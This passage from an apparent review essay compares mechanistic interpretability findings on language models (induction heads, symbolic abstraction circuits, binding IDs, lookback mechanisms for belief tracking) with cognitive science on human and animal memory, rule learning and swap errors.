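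It is also unclear which kind of human memory the text in a model's prompt resembles. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* reports that patients with temporal lobe damage could recall a sequence of three-letter words normally for up to 12 seconds. People without an intact hippocampus can therefore repeat something they have just read. An induction head also works on text the model still has available, but that text can be far longer than what a person could hold in mind for 12 seconds.

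Recurrent networks, an older type than transformers, have a closer counterpart to human context. They read one word at a time and carry an internal state forward. Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory*, studied a recurrent network with an attention mechanism that can bring back earlier states. Its state drifts much as context does in CMR, and the network accounted for free recall data from 171 people as well as CMR did. Transformers have attention but no recurrent state, the part most like a drifting context.

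### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, a model can answer "Cairo". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism behind this ability. Their evidence included the fact that these heads form suddenly during training, just as models get better at using earlier text. They measured this improvement by comparing the loss, a penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, at two points in a text. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, the measure is

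token-loss difference = loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token

A model can improve this score by copying repeated phrases, but it can't copy "Cairo" from a prompt that doesn't contain it. (Some later studies describe heads that match abstract patterns instead of particular tokens.) The score can also rise when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning, apparently because the damage left more tokens that copying could help predict.

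In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. To find the function vector heads, they took each head's average output on one task, such as naming capitals, patched it into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

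Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads and function vector heads barely overlapped, but function vector heads had higher induction scores than most heads, so ablating one group could also remove some of the other. When they prevented this, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy on new tasks about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads reduced it much more. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally. Induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for the token-loss difference in most of the larger models.

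Ji-An and colleagues also ablated the 10% of heads that fitted CMR best and found that most models got worse at in-context learning. But they measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, so the result better supports the claim that these heads help models use distant text than the claim that they help models learn tasks from examples. Ablating a whole head also can't show whether the human-like part of its attention curve matters.

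Induction heads could still be important earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and accuracy on new tasks began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started with high induction scores, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help models develop function vector heads.

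Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model with less incentive to copy. When a pair of adjacent tokens repeated one from earlier in the text, they left the second token of the repeat out of the loss, which excluded about 32% of all tokens. The resulting model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained model at repeating random sequences. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it was nearly as accurate as the normal model (19.5% against 20.6%). When the correct answer was kept out of the examples, it scored 22.1% and the normal model scored 15.1%.

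Function vector heads still developed in this model and still mattered for these tasks, so strong copying doesn't seem necessary for them to form. However, the model did have some weak induction heads, which may have helped.

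## Abstract rules and the dispute over symbols in neural networks

An ordinary induction head needs an earlier occurrence of the current word to copy from. In the list "lamp fox lamp, tin road tin, cup moon", the last word has no earlier occurrence, yet most people would continue with "cup". They notice that the third word of each group repeats the first, a rule usually written ABA, and apply it to new words. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether a neural network can learn such a rule, or only facts about the particular words it has seen.

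### Systematicity, roles and variables

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time could not be models of the mind. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", a property they called systematicity. A system of symbols has this property automatically, because it builds both sentences from the same parts. A network that learns associations might master one sentence and not the other. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, critics mostly replied either that specialised networks are more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that people are less so. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that if a systematic network represented parts and combined them by rules, it would just be a symbolic system built from unusual materials.

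Paul Smolensky proposed a way for networks to represent structure in 1990. Suppose a network represents "cats" as [1, 2] and "dogs" as [3, 1] (invented numbers). If it adds up the words in a sentence, it gets [4, 3] for the two animals whichever one is chasing the other. Smolensky's tensor product representation first combines each word, called a filler, with a vector for its role in the sentence:

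representation = (filler 1 ⊗ role 1) + (filler 2 ⊗ role 2) + …

The sign ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other to get a grid. If the role vectors are [1, 0] for the subject and [0, 1] for the object, the first column of the grid contains the subject and the second contains the object, so the two sentences have different grids. Real role vectors would be less tidy, but a simple calculation can still recover each word.

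Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the words are not real parts of such a grid, so they can't cause anything the network does. Recent interventions provide evidence against this. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced networks' own representations with fitted tensor products and found that the networks' behaviour changed little. They report this kind of structure in seven language models, none of which was designed to have it. They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" described the object instead of the subject, and the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". So a word's role can be changed without changing the word, and doing so affects the network's behaviour.

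The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a different objection in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He argued that people use variables, which are placeholders that anything can fill, and that common kinds of network don't. Someone who sees 1010 copied as 1010 and 0100 copied as 0100 will copy 1111 as 1111. A simple network trained only on even binary numbers, which end in 0, would output 1110, because it has a separate unit for each digit and nothing it learns about the other digits applies to the last one.

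### Infants and made-up words

In 1999, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-syllable sentences that followed one rule, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants looked longer towards the sound when a sentence broke the rule they had heard. The infants couldn't have relied on which syllables tend to follow each other, because all the test syllables were new.

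Infants could have told these two rules apart just by noticing whether a syllable came twice in a row. Another experiment therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both repeat a syllable immediately, and the infants still distinguished them. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied that a network could learn the rule too if it first learned to judge whether two syllables were the same. Marcus objected that this training had supplied the rule.

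### Three stages in Llama-3.1-70B

Language models can do a version of this task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B two complete groups of randomly chosen tokens and the beginning of a third, which the model completed correctly 95% of the time. They looked for a mechanism that was symbolic in two senses. The representation of a variable should be the same whatever fills it, which they call invariance, and it should work as a pointer to content stored elsewhere, which they call indirection.

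Their proposed circuit has three stages. For "lamp fox lamp, tin road tin, cup moon", it would work like this:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads act on the last word of each complete group. At the second "lamp", they find the matching word earlier in the group and copy in its position (first), but not the word itself. This marks the second "lamp" as an instance of A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last words of the complete groups and copy A from them, which predicts that the next word will also be an A.
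3. In later layers, retrieval heads use A as a pointer to the first word of the unfinished group and copy "cup".

Under the ABB rule, the symbol abstraction heads would copy the position of the second word, and the retrieval heads would retrieve "moon".

To separate variables from words, Yang and colleagues patched activity between prompts with the same answer but different rules. The ABB prompt "fox lamp lamp, road tin tin, moon cup" also leads to "cup". Activity that represents only the word "cup" should therefore have no effect when moved from this prompt to the ABA one. Activity that represents the variable should turn A into B and push the model towards "moon". They measured the effect by

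score = (logit of "moon" − logit of "cup") after the patch − the same difference before it

To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the words in the unfinished group. They also measured how similar the heads' outputs were across many prompts, then correlated these similarities with those expected if the heads represented only variables or only words.

| Heads | Patch that changed the answer | Where they attend under ABA | Correlation with variable pattern | Correlation with word pattern |
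|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Rule, at the last word of each complete group | From that word to the first word of its group | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Rule, at the end of the prompt | To the last word of each complete group | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | Word, at the end of the prompt | To the first word of the unfinished group | 0.11 | 0.35 |

When the researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to ablate almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect. The causal evidence for this task is strong because the patches changed the rule and the word separately.

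The symbolic induction heads are largely the same as the model's function vector heads (a correlation of 0.86). They are distinct from ordinary induction heads, as scores for the two types correlated at only 0.11 across the model's heads.

Yang and colleagues found all three types of head in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models they tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in letter puzzles, such as changing "i j k" to "i j l", and in analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. However, the heads that mattered for the verbal analogies often differed from those that mattered for the other tasks. Llama may therefore use the same strategy with partly different components for different tasks, rather than one general-purpose symbol processor.

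### Training small models from scratch

Llama-3.1-70B was trained on a huge amount of text, so its circuit doesn't show what made the symbolic stages develop. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 Small on only the rule task. Each prompt contained one complete group and the first two tokens of another.

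Three heads in an early layer became symbol abstraction heads, a finding supported by the same kinds of causal, attentional and representational evidence as in Llama. But the models applied the rule differently. At the end of the prompt, they kept the two tokens of the unfinished group in separate parts of their activity space, one for role A and one for role B. Later layers always read the answer from the same part. Under only one of the two rules, the layers in between rotated the activity so that the other token moved into that part.

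Classifiers trained on one rule and tested on the other supported this account. In the first five layers, they identified a token's role perfectly whichever rule applied. From layer 7 on, they identified whether the token was the right answer. So these models have an invariant representation of the rule, but they use it to choose between two stored tokens rather than to follow a pointer. Two transformers that solve the same puzzle can therefore share only part of an algorithm.

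Li and Webb then varied the training data and measured how much the models relied on an abstract role. They averaged the activity at the third token separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts, then swapped one average for the other in a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the model then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires.

| What they varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
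|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens that always kept one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The first row is the least surprising, because models with very few training examples failed on new prompts altogether. The second is more informative, because models trained with every token in a fixed role were still almost perfect on ordinary test prompts, but they could succeed by learning which tokens were As and which were Bs. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but those with larger vocabularies passed even if every token had kept one role in training. This is probably because comparing tokens becomes easier than memorising each one's role as the vocabulary grows.

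The flip rates also depend on how long a model has trained. The researchers measured them when a model first reached 95% accuracy, but with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the rate rose sharply if training continued long after that point. A two-layer model with a vocabulary of 50 already had a flip rate of 96% when it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 0% for the standard 12-layer model. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

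### Whether architecture matters

Transformers have several features that look useful for handling symbols. They apply the same weights at every position, their attention compares tokens directly, and the information used to find a token is separate from the information copied from it. Li and Webb removed these features one at a time. Two of the altered transformers still reached a flip rate of 100%, and the third, in which a small network replaced the direct comparison, averaged about 90%. They then trained a multilayer perceptron with no attention, which reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Its flip rate also fell in the same way when tokens kept one role.

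Li and Webb conclude that success on this task depends mainly on data diversity rather than architecture. The experiments do show that attention isn't necessary for it. They also weaken Marcus's objection, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 the perceptron correctly handled tokens in roles where they had never appeared during training.

But this perceptron still differed from Marcus's network, which couldn't copy 1111 and shared nothing between its digits. The perceptron used one table of vectors for all positions and for producing its answer, so "lamp" had the same vector whether it came first or third. Li and Webb did not remove this sharing across positions, an architectural choice that may be one of the most important for learning a rule about sameness.

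The flip rate also tests only whether there is an invariant, usable signal for the rule. With two rules, that signal needs to distinguish just two cases, and Li and Webb say they don't know how the perceptron uses it. The perceptron took about 40,000 training steps to learn (roughly 960,000 prompts) and the transformer about 20,000 (roughly 480,000 prompts), so architecture affected the speed. Factors other than architecture and data may also matter. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, which trained models to match entities across two domains, found that success depended heavily on model size and optimisation details as well as on the data.

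Architecture also limits what a network can do with a rule it has learned. The perceptron, for example, accepted inputs of at most 16 tokens. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al., 2025) showed that a form of transformer can in principle run any symbolic program, but did not address whether training would produce one.

### How symbolic the circuit is

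Language models have often failed when researchers altered a familiar problem. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave GPT models letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and the models' accuracy fell much more than people's. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting along the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code to count. These models date from 2023 or earlier, but the disagreement also applies to circuits. A model can have a mechanism for abstract rules and still answer wrongly because another step fails, or because a shortcut based on familiar text outweighs the mechanism. Yang and colleagues analysed prompts of random tokens, where few such shortcuts exist, so their results don't show how often Llama uses the circuit in ordinary text.

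The circuit's variables are also not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still carry some information about particular tokens. But part of the activity barely depends on which tokens are used. When Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the rule from one set of tokens, it was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that the model probably carries out the three stages approximately rather than exactly.

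People's reasoning isn't fully abstract either. In the selection task that Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most fail with letters and numbers, but many succeed when the rule is about something like a legal drinking age. Content affects language models' reasoning in similar ways. Yang and colleagues suggest that approximate symbols might explain these effects in both people and models, but nobody has traced such an effect to the symbol abstraction heads. A model could also learn the pattern from text that people wrote.

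Both sides of the original dispute can claim support from the circuit. Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that the networks succeeded by developing symbols, as they predicted a successful network would have to. But nobody built the symbols in, which their opponents can say contradicts the claim that abstract reasoning requires an innate system for handling them. *Whither symbols* proposes a compromise in which symbols describe the problem that people and networks solve, while networks provide the algorithm. This seems too weak for the ABA task, where symbols are part of the algorithm too, because Llama's variables are steps toward its answer and changing them changes the answer. Researchers don't have comparable evidence for most other tasks.

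### Comparing infants, animals and models

Infants in Marcus's experiment only had to notice that a sentence was unusual. This required something like what the symbol abstraction heads do, but the infants didn't have to predict a variable or retrieve a new syllable to fill it. Their behaviour is therefore no evidence that infants carry out the two later stages found in Llama.

Even the shared part may work differently. Gervain and colleagues (2008) found that newborns' brains responded more to ABB sequences than to sequences with no repetition, but not more to ABA sequences. This fits a detector for immediate repetition better than a mechanism that compares every syllable with every earlier one, which attention makes easy for a model. Infants' learning also depends on the material. Marcus and colleagues (2007) found that infants learned these rules from speech, but learned them from musical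 tones only if they had heard the rule in speech first. Li and Webb's models had to learn from hundreds of thousands of prompts, while the infants heard two minutes of sentences. Llama's two examples are a closer match for those two minutes, since both the infants and the model had plenty of earlier experience.

Some animals can learn these rules too. Spierings and ten Cate (2016) trained zebra finches and budgerigars to distinguish ABA from AAB strings of sounds. Both species learned the training strings. The budgerigars then sorted strings of new sounds by their structure, while the finches relied on the positions that particular sounds had occupied in training. The finches' strategy resembles the one Li and Webb's models used when tokens always kept one role. But both bird species had the same training, so the difference between them must have come from their brains or earlier experience.

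Recordings from monkeys show that brains can represent the pattern of a sequence separately from its content. Shima and colleagues (2007) trained monkeys to make sequences of four movements, such as push, push, pull, pull. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to a pattern such as AABB whichever movements filled it, so they meet the requirement of invariance. Xie and colleagues (2022) found that when monkeys remembered a series of locations, prefrontal activity kept the first, second and third locations in nearly separate parts of its activity space. These parts resemble the separate spaces for the A and B tokens in Li and Webb's models, as well as Smolensky's roles. Neither study tested whether the brain uses a neural signal for a role to fetch its content, as Llama's retrieval heads do. Researchers could test this by training monkeys to complete ABA and ABB sequences with new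 items, then recording whether a signal for the role appears before the signal for the missing item.

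## Keeping track of which property belongs to which thing

A model that applies the ABA rule has to keep track of which word fills which role. Ordinary text requires similar tracking whenever it describes several things of the same kind. After reading "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", someone who remembers the people and the things they love, but not the pairs, can't say what Tim loves. Psychologists call the question of how a mind stores such pairings the binding problem. They first studied it in vision, where bindings sometimes fail. In 1982, Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt found that people who glimpsed several coloured letters sometimes reported one letter in another's colour.

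If a fact was made up for the prompt, such as that Tim loves tea, a language model has to hold the pairing of Tim and tea in its activations, because it can't have learned that pairing from its training text.

### Tags shared by a pair

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that models mark the members of a pair with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. They mainly studied LLaMA-30b, using prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's. In their account, the model adds a tag to each name and each country:

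activity at "Alice" = vector for Alice + first person tag

activity at "France" = vector for France + first country tag

Bob and Thailand get the second tags. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

This account makes two predictions. The first, factorizability, is that the activity at a token affects the answer only through the token's content and tag. Replacing the activity at "France" with activity from the first country in another prompt, say Italy, should therefore make the model place Alice in Italy and still place Bob in Thailand. The second, position independence, is that if the model matches tags, it shouldn't matter where in the text the tagged activity sits. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by altering the signals that encode each token's position, so that Alice's and Bob's activity appeared to swap places. The results supported both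 predictions. The only sign that position mattered was that countries moved later in the text became slightly more likely as answers, whoever the question was about.

They then changed the tags directly. By averaging over 500 samples, they estimated the difference between the first and second tags, and used it to exchange the tags within a prompt. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text:

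| Question about | No change | Country tags exchanged | Person tags exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Second person | 100% | 3% | 1% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags reversed the pairings, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence that the model uses the tags to track the pairings, at least for prompts with two pairs.

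The tags also worked across tasks. With three pairs, tags from a task about fruits gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for that task's own tags and about 30% with no tags. Tags from a task with short biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering format in which the model bound things by a different mechanism.

### Three ways to find the answer

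A tag for "second pair" could do little more than record the pair's place in the list. Moving the tokens wouldn't change that record once the model had computed it. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, therefore group binding IDs with other accounts in which models retrieve by order. To find out whether order is enough for longer lists, they tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups.

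Their method was to patch activity between two prompts:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Source of the patch: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They patched the last token, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

| Mechanism | What the activity specifies | Answer in the original prompt |
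|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The group that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The item "pie" itself | Pie |
| No effect | – | Tea |

The lexical mechanism is the most intuitive, since it retrieves whatever goes with the name in the question. But it can't answer "Who loves tea?" The model can attend only to earlier words, so when it processes "Tim" it can't yet mark him as the person who loves tea. The word "tea" comes later, so it can store a pointer to Tim. When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it to his name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this mechanism reflexive because the pointer starts from Tim's name and leads back to it.

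In the table, a reflexive pointer to "pie" would look the same as the finished answer "pie". To tell them apart, the researchers repeated the test with a source prompt whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original prompt. If the patch contained a finished answer, the model should have answered "cod". It didn't, but it did when they patched one layer later.

The mix of mechanisms depends on the answer's position in the list and within its group. In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the model relied instead on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive mechanism when it came first. Position became less reliable in the middle as lists grew from 3 groups to 20, which is why studies of very short lists could explain their results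 by order alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score of *i* = positional weight × bell curve centred on the indicated position + lexical weight, if *i* contains the name in the question + reflexive weight, if the pointer leads to *i*

The width of the bell curve varies along the list. To illustrate with invented widths, if the standard deviation were half a group, each group next to the correct one would get 14% as much positional support as the correct one. If it were two groups, each would get 88% as much, and the model could hardly use position to distinguish neighbouring groups.

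The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's outputs on one task and tested it on held-out outputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.95 on average. A version using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely (0.50), because it put all the probability on one group. These figures come from patched runs in which the three mechanisms pointed to different groups. In an ordinary prompt they all point to the same group, so imprecise information about position need not produce a wrong answer.

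### When two boxes swap contents

Pairings can also change within a text. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the prompt then says to swap the contents of R and S. A model could update its record immediately, so that R now goes with the sock, or keep the original record and work out the effect of the swap only when asked a question.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports evidence for the second possibility, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. In this account, R and the rabbit keep the first tag, and S and the sock keep the second. When asked about R, the model finds the first tag, converts it to the second because of the swap instruction, and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentioned it.

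Patching supported this account. Information about the sock reached the answer from its first mention, without passing through an updated representation of Box R. Changing the model's activity at the end of the swap sentence mainly affected the answer for one box. If the model had already rebuilt the whole list by then, the answers for the other boxes should have changed too. Changing the activity just before the answer had a stronger effect for all the boxes.

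Oh and Demberg found that 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads selects which tokens to attend to, much like the "lookback" mechanisms other researchers have described. When Oh and Demberg changed the tag these heads use to search, the heads' main target switched in 47% of cases. When they also changed the tags on the earlier tokens to match, the rate fell to 12%, close to the 6% from a random direction, as expected if the heads work by matching tags. In two Llama models, the second change didn't cancel the first, so the evidence for matching is weaker there. The main tests involved only three boxes and a single swap.

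People seem to update at least some pairings as they read. Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987) had people read about a character who either put on or took off a sweatshirt before going jogging. Readers later recognised the word "sweatshirt" faster if he was wearing it. A reader who only stored the sentence about the sweatshirt and waited for a question would have had no reason to treat the two versions differently. But a story about one jogger is much easier to picture than a list of boxes, and people might wait to update the pairings when there are more to track.

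### How much people can hold

People and models differ most clearly in how many items they can keep track of. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same ten memory tasks. The 50 human participants could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while all nine models made no errors on lists of up to 20 digits, the longest tested. The human figure fits George Miller's estimate of seven, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks, where a chunk can be a familiar group such as a year.

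When people recall a list in order, they do worst in the middle, and they often get the right items in the wrong places. Someone who sees 6 1 9 4 7 2 might say 6 1 4 9 7 2. These swaps are most common between neighbours and become rarer with distance. People also mix up letters that sound alike, such as B and V, even when a letter that sounds different stands between them.

In visual memory, the corresponding mistake is a swap error. A typical experiment briefly shows several coloured shapes in different places, then marks one place and asks for the colour that was there. People sometimes give the colour of another shape. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *A flexible Bayesian non-parametric mixture model reveals multiple dependencies of swap errors*, describe a standard way to separate this from other mistakes:

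distribution of answers = answers near the right colour + answers near another item's colour + random guesses

Each part has a weight that researchers estimate from many trials.

The distinction matters to a long dispute about why memory is limited. In slot accounts, people have a fixed number of places, about three or four, and an item either gets a place or is lost. In resource accounts, people divide a limited supply of precision among all the items. With four slots and eight items, half the answers should be guesses. With a shared resource, people should remember all eight items, but each less exactly. Bays, Catalao and Husain (2009) argued for a resource, partly because many apparent guesses were swap errors, which show that the person remembered a colour. In support of slots, Adam, Vogel and Awh (2017) found that when people reported every item in a six-item display, many answers looked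 like pure guesses. But precision falls as displays get larger, even below the slot limit. A simple slot account doesn't predict this, though versions that let one item occupy several slots can explain it.

### Slots in the prefrontal cortex and in models

Neuroscientists also use "slot" for a part of a neural population's activity space that holds one item. In *A tale of two algorithms*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical theory in which the prefrontal cortex keeps sequences in structured, controllable slots. They contrast this with the hippocampus, which stores memories in the connections between neurons. The theory accounts for recordings from tasks ranging from learning a list to recalling an item from a cue. It also fits the nearly separate codes for successive locations in monkeys' prefrontal activity. Slots in this sense don't settle the dispute about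 capacity, because items in overlapping slots could interfere with each other to varying degrees, as a resource account predicts.

Language models also hold the pairings in a prompt in their activity rather than in their connections. But the prefrontal cortex has to fit every item into the same population of neurons, while a model has a separate residual stream for each token. The model can store "Tim loves tea" at the tokens where it appeared and retrieve it later. This is probably much of why models can handle lists that no person could hold in mind.

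A single residual stream is more limited. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) had Qwen3-32B read descriptions of eight characters. While the model read about one character, probes could recover both that character's traits and the previous character's. The model kept the two sets of traits in separate slots, whose directions were almost uncorrelated (0.11). It used the previous character's slot to answer who came after Alice, but not to answer whether anyone in the story was tall, even though a probe could read that answer from the slot too.

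This limit appears in sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food". The word "food" goes with both people, so a model may need to store two pairings at one token. Several large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled with questions about such sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them, but nobody has traced how.

### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

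When researchers force Gemma-2-2B to rely on position, it confuses neighbouring groups much as people do. In the patched runs where no single mechanism explained the answer, wrong answers became rarer the farther they were from the indicated group. People's transposition errors show the same pattern. In ordinary prompts, though, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms usually correct these errors.

Instructing models to imitate human memory doesn't bring out these mistakes. When Wang and colleagues told models that people have limited memory, 87% of the models' wrong digit lists were still the right length, compared with 55% of people's. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models. Swapping two neighbouring digits makes both wrong, and dropping a digit shifts all the later ones. The models tended to change a digit or two in the middle of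 an otherwise correct list.

The evidence on similarity is harder to compare. People make more swap errors when another item resembles the cue, for example when it is close to the marked place. Feng and Steinhardt found that LLaMA-13b's accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance, when they made the tags of two pairs nearly the same. Similar tags therefore cause confusion, but the tags represent pairs rather than names. The result doesn't show that the model would confuse Ann with Anna, as people confuse B with V.

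Some errors in both people and language models may happen at retrieval rather than in storage. Most research on swap errors suggests that people stored the right pairings and then selected the wrong item. Radmard and colleagues found an exception when people saw patches of moving dots and had to recall a patch's location from the direction its dots had moved. Swaps were most likely between patches that were close together and whose dots moved in opposite directions, which suggests that people had sometimes stored the wrong pairing.

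In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models lists of eight pairs followed by 64 random tokens. Among models with enough errors to analyse, a probe recovered the right answer in about 32% of failures on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight. In a similar task, steering eight models towards the probe's answer raised their accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. So some failures happen after the model has stored the right pair. The probe missed the right answer in most failures, and those could have arisen either during storage or afterwards. Repeating the steering on four other small models, without tuning it for each one, corrected at most 19% of errors.

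Training a network to do well at a memory task doesn't by itself produce the errors people make. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting Up for Failure*, trained recurrent networks to recall one of two colours. Networks trained for accuracy never made swap errors, in which the other item's colour is reported, even with extra noise or with the two items unusually close together. Networks trained to reproduce swap errors did make them, but their activity resembled recordings from macaques only if the training made swaps more common between items with similar cues. Language models' confusion of neighbouring items is more interesting in light of this result, because they weren't trained to make that mistake.

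Weaker performance in the middle of a list is less informative, because almost any system with a blurred sense of position would show it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare it with people's better memory for the beginning and end. Suppose the bell curve has a standard deviation of two groups everywhere in a list of 20, and the system picks groups in proportion to the curve's height. The system would be right 20% of the time in the middle and 33% at either end, simply because the first and last groups have neighbours on only one side. Gemma-2-2B's positional signal is also more blurred in the middle, which adds to the difference.

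People also remember the two ends of a list better for other reasons. They rehearse the first few words more often, and the last few are still fresh in memory. In 1966, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz had people count for 30 seconds after hearing a list, which removed the advantage for the last words but not for the first. A model doesn't rehearse, and it can still access earlier words after extra text is added. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to a total of 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, Gemma-2-2B lost nearly all positional information about the first half of the list except for the first group, and kept more of it for the second half. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

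## Tracking what others believe

When a character in a story is wrong about where something is, the reader has to keep track of both where it is and where the character thinks it is. Psychologists test this ability with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. A child then has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. The task is the standard test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, think or want.

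### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about simple stories from CausalToM, a dataset they built. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Bob can observe Carla's actions, but she can't observe his, so only Bob knows what is in the bottle.

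| Character | Bottle | Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Bob believes it contains | Beer | Coffee |
| Carla believes it contains | Unknown | Coffee |

In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored alongside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at that token finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the payload. In these stories, the pointers and addresses are mostly ordering IDs, which mark each character, object or drink as the first or second of its kind and are closely related to binding IDs.

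When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model goes through three steps:

1. **Ordering IDs.** Bob and the bottle get the IDs for first character and first object. Carla and the cup get the second ones.
2. **Binding lookback.** The activity at "beer" includes copies of Bob's and the bottle's IDs (the address) and beer's own ID, "first drink" (the payload). The model copies the IDs of the character and object in the question to the last token, where they act as a pointer and retrieve "first drink".
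3. **Answer lookback.** "First drink" now becomes a pointer. Between layers 52 and 56 of the model's 80, the last token uses it to find the drink with that ID and copies "beer".

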